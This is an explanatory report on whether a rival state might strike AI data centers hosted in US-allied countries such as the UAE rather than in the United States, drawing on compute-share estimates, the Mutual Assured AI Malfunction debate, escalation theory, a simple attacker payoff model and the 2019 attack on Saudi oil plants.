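# Would a rival strike AI data centers in allied countries instead of the United States?

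## What is allied-hosted compute, and what would protecting it mean?

Allied-hosted compute is artificial intelligence (AI) hardware that is located in a country allied or partnered with the United States and that American firms own, supply or use. "Compute" means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. Most of the world's compute is in the United States. Smaller amounts are in Europe, Japan and the Persian Gulf, where several governments want much more. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. The strikes turned a mostly theoretical question into a practical one: would a rival that feared American dominance in AI attack sites like these, expecting a milder response than if it attacked the United States itself?

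### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a very large warehouse of computers with its own electrical and cooling systems. Racks hold the servers, each server carries several AI chips, and fast cables join the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's capital cost.

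The industry measures a data center's size by the power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. In December 2025, the data center in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on a little over 200 MW.

AI data centers do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips run in step for weeks or months while software adjusts the billions of internal numbers that make up a model. Inference is running a finished model, as when a user types a question and the chips compute an answer. A single answer needs few chips and mostly does not depend on what other users are asking, so an operator with spare capacity elsewhere can move the work. A training run is harder to break up, but no customer is waiting on it second by second, so a firm can put it wherever power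 is plentiful. Developers also use a lot of inference in their own research, so the two kinds of work are not fully separate. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) therefore counts research inference as part of frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day.

The type of site also matters. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area where a company such as Amazon rents out general computing for storage, websites, banking systems, government records and some AI. It has thousands of customers and may have little to do with frontier models. An AI campus puts hundreds of megawatts or more of AI chips in one place, often for one or two developers. The Amazon buildings that Iran damaged belonged to cloud regions, and the big AI campus in the Gulf was still under construction.

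### Where the compute is

The newest estimate of national shares of AI compute comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% or so in other countries. Epoch AI based these figures on customs records and added the chips that China makes for itself.

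Phillips-Robins and colleagues arrive at a smaller remainder. For 2025 they put the United States at around 75%, China at 14% and the European Union below 5%, which leaves somewhere between 6% and 11% for the Gulf, Japan, Britain and all other countries together. The estimates cover different periods and rest on different data, so the gap is no great surprise. On either one, the Gulf and Japan must each hold a small slice, and they share the remainder with some large hosts. Seven of the nine AI sites that drew the most power in November 2026 were American and the other two were in Johor, Malaysia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data. (Epoch AI's site-by-site tracking covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute, as its researchers explain in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the ranking could be missing some sites.)

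Europe and Japan have plenty of ordinary data centers but lack AI compute on the American scale. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from IDCA, an industry body, puts data center capacity at 5.5 GW in Germany, 2.0 GW in Britain and 1.7 GW in Japan, out of 67.7 GW worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, counts at least four hubs in Japan suited to advanced AI work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the role of Britain, Germany and Japan in AI supercomputers as marginal.

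Forecasts for the end of the decade differ widely. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses companies' disclosed plans to project 48.5 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, with 73% of it in the United States, 2.5 GW in China and 1.4 GW in Britain, which ranks third. *Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 forecasting project, puts capacity in Europe alone at 21 GW by 2031. They cannot both be right, and the sites where construction has started are a safer guide.

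The largest allied-hosted AI data center project in the regions at issue is in Abu Dhabi, where the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5 GW "UAE–US AI Campus" in May 2025. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full size, it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project.

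Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster named after the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them, and projects that the cluster will reach the full gigawatt in early 2028. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on December 8 that builders had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data center company, Khazna, is now commissioning them. Plans for the other 4 GW are much less settled. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the Emirati authorities were revising the plan, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources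 say*, 2026). G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

Saudi Arabia has the other big Gulf program. Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi daily Al-Eqtisadiah (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026).

The table is current as of early December 2026, and each row gives the date of the latest report. The entries for Japan and much of Europe are programs or national totals.

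| Site or program | Owner | Main user | Power | Status | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gulf** | | | | | |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely owner of the chips) | OpenAI | 1,000 MW | Under construction; first 200 MW in commissioning (Dec 2026) | Epoch AI, Telecompaper |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | G42 and partners | — | 4,000 MW | Announced; plan under revision (Sept 2026) | The Straits Times |
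| Khazna site, Ajman, UAE | Khazna (G42) | — | 100 MW | Awaiting delivery (Dec 2026) | Nagraj |
| Amazon cloud regions, UAE and Bahrain | Amazon | General cloud customers | — | Running, with disruption (Sept 2026) | The Straits Times |
| Humain program, Saudi Arabia | Humain | — | Over 6,000 MW | Planned (Sept 2026) | Al-Eqtisadiah |
| **Europe** | | | | | |
| EU "AI Gigafactories", up to five | — | — | About 100,000 chips each | Announced; no construction (June 2026) | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
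| French–Emirati joint venture, over $30 billion | Backers include the Emirati fund MGX | — | — | Announced (June 2026) | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| AI sites in Britain, national total | Various | Various | 1,400 MW in 2030 | Projection (Nov 2026) | *AI climate trajectories* |
| **Japan** | | | | | |
| AI hubs, at least four | — | — | — | Running (2025) | ITU |
| Further large sites | — | — | Several hundred MW each | Planned | Europe 2031 |

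Stargate UAE is a large building project, but even at its full gigawatt it would be about 2% of the world's compute in 2030, based on the lower forecast of 48.5 GW.

A site's location also doesn't reliably show who depends on it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and customers can use most of it from another continent. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm is headquartered from the country where its facilities are, and note that neither connection alone gives a government control. Stargate UAE, for example, is a project on Emirati land for an American developer, using American chips that are probably Emirati property.

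### Why American firms build abroad

The United States has most of the compute and builds quickly, so it isn't obvious why its firms should build elsewhere. Cheap electricity, the usual explanation, is a weak one, because chips make up most of the cost of compute and are priced about the same everywhere. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, the World Bank economist Lokshin (2026) calculates that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% across 85 countries. Small differences in regulation, finance and trust can outweigh that gap. Lokshin also lists geopolitical alignment with the buyer as a factor, which would help explain why the host countries tend to be friendly to the United States.

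Speed matters more than the price of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center in ten countries and found that in the United States, each year of delay costs about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling the electricity price would cost $441 million. They estimate that getting from project approval to running chips takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The Emirati government can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first.

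Two months is a small advantage, though, and the estimate predates the war. In the model's scenario of a long conflict, with a year's delay and high insurance premiums, the UAE drops from first place to sixth. The stronger reason to build abroad is that construction in the United States may slow down, because grid connections take years and 71% of American adults told Gallup in March 2026 that they opposed an AI data center in their area. A one-year delay would put the United States fifth in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

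Capital is a second attraction, at least in the Gulf. Frontier developers need enormous sums, and Emirati and Saudi sovereign wealth funds have them. In return for advanced American chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for another Washington think tank, puts the planned supply at 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Egan favors such deals as a way to crowd out Chinese technology, but wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies.

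Companies build data centers in Germany to serve customers there, not for speed or Gulf money. Brookings stresses that an inference site close to its users responds with less delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this hardly matters for most AI use today, though it may for robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Privacy and data sovereignty laws probably matter more for now, because they require firms to process some data inside the country whatever the cost. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) notes that the Nordic countries also attract data centers with hydropower, wind and cold air.

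Sites built to serve local users mostly do inference. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described Stargate UAE similarly, as having enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. It is therefore unclear how much losing such a site would slow American frontier development.

### What protection means

Deterring an attack means persuading an opponent not to try it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make the attacker suffer in return. Deterrence by denial makes the attack too unlikely to achieve its aim to be worth attempting. Deterrence is "extended" when one state, the patron, threatens to respond to an attack on another.

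The defense of West Germany in the Cold War had all of these elements. The United States had promised to defend its NATO allies and threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear retaliation if it invaded (punishment). American, West German and British divisions stood ready to stop a Soviet army near the border (denial). The American soldiers also made a U.S. response more likely, because an invasion would have killed many of them and no president could easily have ignored that. The allies still worried, and in 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. Any patron faces a version of that question, because it has to convince a rival that it will accept danger to itself to defend someone else's territory.

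For a data center, punishment would mean threatening to retaliate against whoever struck it. Denial could mean air defenses, stronger buildings, or spare capacity elsewhere that made the strike pointless. The Emirati plan to disperse the campus is a form of denial. An American threat to retaliate would be a much larger commitment, and the Brookings researchers warn that the United States could drift into new commitments if training clusters that are slow to rebuild became concentrated abroad.

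The Cold War promise covered people and territory. A strike on a data center might kill nobody, and the building might not be American property, so a rival could reasonably doubt that the United States would fight over it. The weak-link claim is that a rival could therefore damage American AI by attacking compute in an allied country, and expect a weaker response than the same attack in Texas would bring. If that is right, the sites abroad are the weak link in American AI, however well the United States protects the ones at home.

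## Why might a rival strike an ally's data center instead of an American one?

The argument has four steps. A rival comes to fear that American AI will leave it at the mercy of the United States. It decides that destroying some of the computers would be safer than waiting. It rules out those on American soil, because attacking them could end in nuclear war. It then looks for American compute in other countries, where it expects Washington to respond with less force. Writers on AI strategy have debated the first two steps at length and the third a fair amount, but have hardly discussed the fourth.

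### The motive for sabotage

The best-known case for the first two steps is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate all other states and might even neutralize their nuclear weapons. If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. Since every major power can foresee this, none can count on winning a race to superintelligence. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

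MAIM resembles MAD only loosely. Under MAD, a state holds back because its victim would retaliate. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack first, and a state that races ahead would mainly lose its project, which makes MAIM closer to denial than to punishment. The sabotage could escalate from spying to secret tampering with training runs, then to open cyberattacks, and only after that to "kinetic" attacks, meaning physical ones such as missile strikes. The harshest step would be threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the kinetic step is probably unnecessary, given how much hackers and insiders could do.

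All of this depends on what the rival believes about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that states have an incentive for preventive war if they think human-level AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if the owner can't credibly promise not to use it. A government that finds this idea far-fetched has no such incentive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely.

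Critics of MAIM have mostly asked whether the threat would work. One problem is the red line, the act that is supposed to trigger sabotage. Everybody recognizes a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask at what point American progress would become too much for China. Hendrycks's usual answer is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs its own successors without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line comes so late that a rival might have no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years, and that vague red lines can deter anyway. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could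 bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. This is a fair point about the American power grid, but it is much less obvious that the same vagueness protects a grid in Abu Dhabi.

A second problem is that AI progress is hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that spies count chips and data centers, while better algorithms may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed far less hardware than its American competitors. A state could miss a breakthrough like that, or attack a harmless project that happened to use a lot of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose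 would help. Inspections might help, but until they exist, a rival has to act on what it can see. Large data centers are the easiest to see, so a rival could target a conspicuous one abroad regardless of what its chips are being used for.

A strike might only delay AI development. Wildeford and Delaney note that owners can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. The MIRI essay reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going at a slower pace. Sabotage had not stopped AI development in any game the writer had seen, though the sample is small. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but they think sabotage would still raise its costs, show that its rivals were serious and push it toward less risky methods. But a rival that expects only a delay has to decide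 how much danger that delay is worth.

The most important objection here is that the sabotage itself might be deterrable, which Wildeford and Delaney call the biggest problem with MAIM. They argue that if China fired missiles at an American data center, it would risk nuclear war, and its leaders might prefer to take their chances with American superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then mount attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen. Delaney lists fierce retaliation, "especially" for kinetic strikes on American soil, among the reasons China might hold back.

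That "especially" is about as close as the debate comes to discussing compute hosted by allies. The deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* does not consider a site on an ally's territory, and neither do the critiques by Wildeford and Delaney and by MIRI. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply describes allies as onlookers worried that an American project might get out of control. Arnold mentions European laboratories, but only as more places for spies to watch. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that clusters of data centers will become plausible targets as computing spreads among states, but it does not address whether an attacker would rather hit an ally's.

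The omission is odd, because a rival that feared retaliation for a missile strike on Texas would naturally consider American compute abroad. But MAIM gives it less reason to strike there than this suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centers that serve consumers, and sites abroad are likely to be used mostly for local users' inference. (An intelligence recursion would also run on inference, with thousands of AIs doing research at once, so a site abroad could become a target if its user switched it to research.) Location also matters much less for a cyberattack. A hacker can reach a server in Texas about as easily as one in Abu Dhabi, and Delaney regards cyberattacks between rivals as already normal. The claim that allied sites are the weak link therefore applies mainly to kinetic strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues think no state should need.

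### Horizontal escalation

Strategists say a conflict escalates when it crosses a threshold that at least one side considers important. Vertical escalation raises the intensity, for example through heavier weapons or attacks on new kinds of target. Horizontal escalation widens the conflict, and *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague think tank HCSS, describes it as a sidestep into another place, time or domain. A state at war with the United States would be escalating horizontally if it hit a data center in a country that had stayed out of the fighting. If it had already been bombing air bases in that country, hitting a commercial data center there would be vertical escalation, because only the kind of target would be new.

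In peacetime, a strike on an ally's data center would start a conflict rather than widen one, which is a much bigger decision. The weak-link claim is therefore most plausible once a war has begun. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on AI infrastructure would look less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

The United States once considered this kind of strategy for itself. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons 2019) describes a secret 1980 Pentagon paper that assessed ten ways to hit back elsewhere, including strikes on Cuba, if the Soviet Union invaded Iran, where American forces would have been at a disadvantage. Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, thought that the feasible options, such as Cuba, mattered too little to Moscow to change its behavior in Iran, and that the options important enough to Moscow weren't feasible enough to rely on.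 The scholar Joshua Epstein argued similarly in 1983 that the easiest targets would have little coercive value, that the most valuable would carry the highest risk of further escalation, and that Washington could not be sure how the Kremlin valued any of them, especially during a war.

Fitzsimmons found the same trade-off in a newer case, a hypothetical Russian invasion of the Baltic states. The United States could strike Russian forces in Syria fairly easily and with only a modest risk of escalation, because Syria isn't Russian territory. For the same reason, losing those forces would probably not persuade Moscow to give up a gamble as large as a Baltic invasion.

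An allied data center resembles those Russian forces in Syria. It is outside the homeland, so attacking it is less dangerous, and its loss would hurt the United States less. If the attacker wants to frighten Washington into slowing its AI programs, Epstein's objection fully applies.

A target's coercive value and the victim's willingness to retaliate tend to rise together, because both depend on how much the victim cares about the target. This link is weaker if the aim is to destroy computing power, because a data center's military value depends on what its chips are doing. If an American developer moved a large share of its frontier research to a country few Americans know much about, a strike could do a lot of damage while the American public had little appetite for retaliation. That combination would make the host a weak link, which is why the Brookings warning about frontier clusters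 abroad matters more than the total amount of compute there.

The attacker could still misjudge the threshold for escalation. During NATO's bombing campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defense target because the missiles suited the job, but Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. A rival might likewise see an Amazon data center as a minor commercial target, while Washington sees a strike on it as an attack on the United States. Washington itself may not know in advance how it would view such a strike.

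### Salami tactics

A rival worried about crossing a threshold can try to stay below it with salami tactics, a series of steps that are each too small to justify a response. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated these tactics in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child puts its feet in, then wades a little, then goes deeper, and no single step seems to the parent to justify a punishment.

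In territorial disputes, states usually make small gains by fait accompli, taking something small and leaving the victim to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war to undo it. According to the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, the political scientist Dan Altman found only four cases since 1945 in which a state used brute force to try to absorb another state whole, compared with 65 faits accomplis. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman concludes that a state can credibly deter an all-out attack and still fail to deter a small grab. Similarly, an American promise that deters a rival from invading Japan might not deter it from damaging one building there.

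*Salami Tactics* (2021), by the political scientist Richard Maass, lists five conditions that make the approach attractive: retaliating would do the victim serious harm, the loss is unlikely to be reversed, the grab is easy, the attacker can calm fears that it will come back for more, and more gains are available. Data centers fit some of these well. Retaliating against a nuclear power would certainly risk serious harm, no counterattack can restore burned chips, and there are other sites to hit next. Calming fears is harder, because the host and its neighbors might see one strike as a special case but by the third would assume that more were coming.

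A state that seizes islands one at a time keeps each of them, but an attacker that burns a data center holds nothing afterward, and the owner can start rebuilding or move the work. The damage adds up only if strikes come faster than repairs. Probably more important, each unanswered strike also lowers the attacker's estimate of the chance that the next one will bring retaliation.

### A model of the attacker's choice

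A simple model combines these considerations. Let V be the value the attacker places on the damage, p the probability that the patron retaliates, and R the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker. The attacker's payoff is V − pR if it strikes and zero if it does nothing. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose destroying an American site is worth 100 to the attacker, and retaliation is 90% likely and would cause harm of 200. The expected value of the strike is 100 − 0.9 × 200 = −80, so the attacker leaves the site alone. Suppose destroying an allied site is worth only 20, but retaliation is 30% likely and would cause harm of 50. The expected value is then 20 − 0.3 × 50 = +5, so the attacker gains by striking.

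| Case | V | p | R | Added cost from the host | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American site | 100 | 0.9 | 200 | 0 | −80 |
| Allied site | 20 | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | +5 |
| Allied site, and the host retaliates | 20 | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | −5 |
| Allied site, and the patron is likelier to retaliate | 20 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | −5 |
| Allied site, and spare capacity halves the damage | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | −5 |

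Any one of three modest changes would turn the small gain into a loss: the host adding 10 in retaliation of its own (which the model treats as certain), p rising to 0.5, or redundancy cutting V to 10. The gain is already zero when p reaches 0.4. By contrast, the American site would stay unattractive even if p fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

In the model, a strike on an ally can be far less dangerous for the rival than a strike on the United States and still leave it worse off than not attacking. At p = 0.5, the allied strike has a payoff of −5, compared with −80 for a strike on the United States and zero for not attacking. The weak-link claim holds only if the allied strike's payoff is above zero or the rival has already decided that it must strike something.

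Greater fear can make the American site the better target. If the rival becomes so alarmed by American AI that it values all damage twice as much, the American strike is worth 200 − 180 = 20 and the allied one 40 − 15 = 25. If it values the damage three times as much, the payoffs are 120 and 45, so the American site is the better target. With these numbers, the allied site is the best choice only for a rival that is moderately worried. A rival in the desperate state that MAIM describes would strike the United States, because most of the compute is there.

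The V of 20 is probably too high for any one site in Europe, because the whole continent has so little AI compute. It may be too low for Stargate UAE once that site reaches its full gigawatt. The value of p is mostly a guess, and a rival would have to guess it too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for Washington to commit to specific responses to attacks on American AI infrastructure, and says that a clear posture would fill a "significant gap" in U.S. strategy. Its examples are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which would hurt an attacker much less than air strikes would.

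The model's biggest simplification is R, which doesn't distinguish likely, limited retaliation from a tiny chance of catastrophe. A 30% chance of losing 50 and a 1% chance of losing 1,500 both give an expected loss of 15, but few governments would treat them as equal. Because the United States has nuclear weapons, even a strike on a data center in Abu Dhabi carries some small risk of catastrophe, and cautious leaders would give that risk more weight than the model does.

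### Target substitution

In reality the attacker has many sites to choose from, not just two, and protecting one can send the attacker to another. The political scientist Robert Powell analyzed this problem in 2007 for a defender who must spread a limited budget over many sites and an attacker who sees how they are protected before choosing a target. The defender does best by spending first on the site the attacker finds most attractive, until it is no more attractive than the second. The defender should then protect those two together until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on until the money runs out.

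For example, an attacker might gain 5 from striking one allied site and 3 from striking another. If the first site's host buys enough air defense to lower that payoff to −5, the attacker will strike the second site instead and still gain 3. This protects the first host, but for the patron it reduces the attacker's gain by only 2, and it makes the second host the target. To prevent an attack, the defenders have to bring the payoff at every site below zero.

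In the model, fortifying data centers in the United States would push attacks onto allies only if the rival were very frightened. The rival in the first version had no intention of attacking the American site, so fortifying it wouldn't change the rival's choice. For the very frightened rival, the American strike was worth 120 and the allied one 45. If fortification cut the value of the American damage from 300 to 200, the American strike would be worth only 20 and the allied site would become the better target.

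Hardening one site shifts the danger to other sites. A threat to retaliate for an attack on any site would avoid this if the rival believed it equally for each host country, which it may not. If the attacker mainly wants to hurt the host or unsettle American investors, striking an oil terminal or a port might serve just as well, and even perfect protection of data centers would leave those targets exposed.

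### The host's reaction and the attacker's reach

In the model, the host adds a fixed 10 to the attacker's costs. A real host could add far more by opening its bases and airspace to American forces or by joining the war. States that widened a war to gain an advantage have suffered heavily for it. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 to reach France, and this brought Britain into the war. Its unrestricted submarine campaign, meant to starve Britain, then brought in the United States much sooner than Berlin had expected.

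Hosts don't always react like that. Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, hoping to draw it in and split the American-led coalition, but Israel stayed out. A small state within easy reach of a powerful neighbor might decide it is safest to ask the Americans to move their servers elsewhere. An attacker that expected this reaction would count the host's fear as a political gain and include it in V, along with the damage to the machines. The host's reaction could therefore raise or lower the payoff, and with a margin of only +5, it could easily determine the attacker's choice.

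Finally, a rival may hit an allied site because it can't hit an American one. Iran has no missile that can reach Texas. An Iranian strike on a data center across the Gulf therefore wouldn't prove the weak-link claim, because Iran's limited range could explain the choice without any calculation about retaliation. Russia and China can reach both allied and American sites, so their choices would be better evidence. For a state with shorter reach, the useful evidence is which targets it chooses among those it can hit, for example whether it strikes a company's data center but spares a nearby base full of American soldiers.

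## What did the United States do after the 2019 attack on Saudi oil plants?

Before 2026, the closest thing to a test of the weak-link claim came on 14 September 2019, when drones and cruise missiles hit two plants belonging to Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. One was Abqaiq, the largest oil-processing plant in the world, and the other was at the Khurais oil field. Iran was almost certainly behind the attack, but it didn't attack the American bases within its range. The United States responded with sanctions, air defenses, troops and a cyber operation, but it didn't bomb anything.

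### The attack and the evidence against Iran

The attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, over half of the country's production and about 5% of world supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*. Brent crude, the international benchmark, closed at $60.22 a barrel on the Friday before the attack and $69.02 on the Monday after. By 27 September it had fallen to $1.58 above its pre-attack price.

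Prices fell back because Aramco recovered quickly. It filled orders from storage and restored capacity to 11.3 million barrels a day before the end of September, according to sources briefed on the work, in a Reuters story published by Hart Energy. Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, credited local suppliers and the redundancy built into the plants, according to Oil Review Middle East's *Oil production capacity to hit 12 mn bpd by November*. The physical repairs took longer. In mid-October, Aramco was still working on four key pieces of equipment and hoped to finish by the end of November, according to *Aramco hopes to repair remaining damage from attacks by end-Nov* (Astakhova, 2019).

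The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that Saudi Arabia had been fighting since 2015, claimed the attack. A United Nations panel of experts didn't believe them. The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* quotes the panel's finding that the weapons could not have reached the plants from Houthi territory. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute writes that, by the panel's numbers, the drones could fly at most 900 km and the missiles 800 km, while the nearer plant was 1,000 km away. The weapons had also approached from the north, and Yemen is to the south.

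The panel did not name Iran as the attacker. According to the International Crisis Group, the UN Secretariat concluded in 2020 that the missiles and drones it had examined were of Iranian origin. Iranian-made weapons could have been fired by someone else, however. Iran denied any part in the attack, and its foreign minister said the Secretariat had relied on forged documents.

The most detailed account of the decision is a Reuters investigation, which The National published as *How Iran's generals planned the Saudi Aramco attack*. Four people, three of them officials familiar with the meetings, described at least five meetings where Iranian commanders discussed how to punish the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and restoring sanctions. The commanders considered attacking American military bases but chose Saudi oil instead, because mass casualties at the bases could provoke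 fierce American retaliation. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, approved the plan on condition that it hit no civilians or Americans.

If this account is right, Iran's reasoning in 2019 matched the weak-link claim, with oil plants in place of data centers. Iran's limited range can't explain the choice either, because it could have hit the bases. The account depends on anonymous sources, and Iran's mission to the UN denied all of it, including that the meetings took place. But it is consistent with the attack, which did enormous damage and caused no reported deaths.

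### The American response

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran on the day of the attack. President Trump tweeted the next day that the United States was "locked and loaded" but was waiting to hear whom the Saudis held responsible and "under what terms we would proceed" (Fortune, 2019).

On 16 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had promised to protect the Saudis, and he said he had not. According to the White House transcript, he said it was an attack on Saudi Arabia and "wasn't an attack on us", but that the United States would certainly help and the Saudis would pay. About an hour later, another reporter asked if a military strike would be a proportionate response, and he said yes. He also said that the loss of oil would not affect the United States, according to a second White House transcript. By 18 September he sounded more wary, asking reporters, "How did going into Iraq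 work out?" (Wingrove, 2019, *Trump Says There's Time for 'Dastardly' Response to Saudi Attack*).

The administration took its first concrete measures on 20 September, when it imposed new sanctions on Iran's central bank and announced that more troops would go to Saudi Arabia. A week later, the Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Deployment of U.S. Forces and Equipment* (2019) listed one Patriot air-defense battery, four radars and about 200 personnel. On 11 October, the Pentagon added two fighter squadrons, two more Patriot batteries and a THAAD missile-defense system, a package involving about 3,000 personnel. "Do not mistake our restraint for weakness," Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned in the Department of Defense's *U.S. Sends Additional Capabilities to Saudi Arabia* (2019).

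Two American officials told Reuters that the United States also responded with a secret cyber operation in late September. They said it targeted Iran's ability to spread propaganda, and one said it affected physical hardware. The Reuters story, carried by Dawn as *US carried out secret cyber strike on Iran*, describes the operation as apparently more limited than the American cyber operations earlier that year.

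So Iran did face some retaliation. In the model of the attacker's choice, the probability of some retaliation (p) was high, but the harm it did (R) was low. Iran was already under heavy sanctions, so another round probably hurt it less.

### Did it matter that no Americans died?

One explanation for the restraint is that the attack killed no Americans. Three months earlier, Pompeo had privately warned Iran that the death of even one American service member would bring a military counterattack, according to Gulf News' *Pompeo warns Iran about trigger for US military action*. If so, whether the United States would retaliate depended mainly on American deaths and much less on damage to property or oil.

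The events of that June fit the idea. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and the United States prepared to strike three Iranian targets. According to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019), Trump wrote that he called off the strikes ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that 150 people could die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He had already told reporters, in remarks carried by Good Morning America, that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference".

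On 27 December 2019, a rocket attack on a base near Kirkuk in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia backed by Iran, and bombed it two days later. Supporters of the militia stormed the American embassy compound in Baghdad. On 3 January an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian general who ran the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad. The contractor's death set off these events, but the administration justified killing Soleimani by saying that an attack was coming. The Iran Primer's *Part 4* collects interviews in which Pompeo claimed that dozens if not hundreds of American lives were at stake, without giving details of the plot.

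After the United States killed one of Iran's most important generals, *Pompeo: US may hit more Iranian leaders if Iran retaliates* reports that Trump threatened to hit 52 Iranian sites if Iran struck "any Americans, or American assets". Iran then openly fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. More than 100 of the troops suffered brain injuries, but none died, and Trump responded with sanctions. This is the most informative case because nobody doubted who had fired the missiles or whom they were aimed at, so neither uncertainty about the attacker nor the victims' nationality can explain the restraint. Trump may simply have wanted to stop after killing the general.

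| Attack | American deaths | American use of force in reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American drone, June 2019 | 0 | Air strike prepared, then cancelled |
| Saudi oil plants, September 2019 | 0 | None |
| Base near Kirkuk, December 2019 | 1 | Air strikes on the militia, then the killing of Soleimani |
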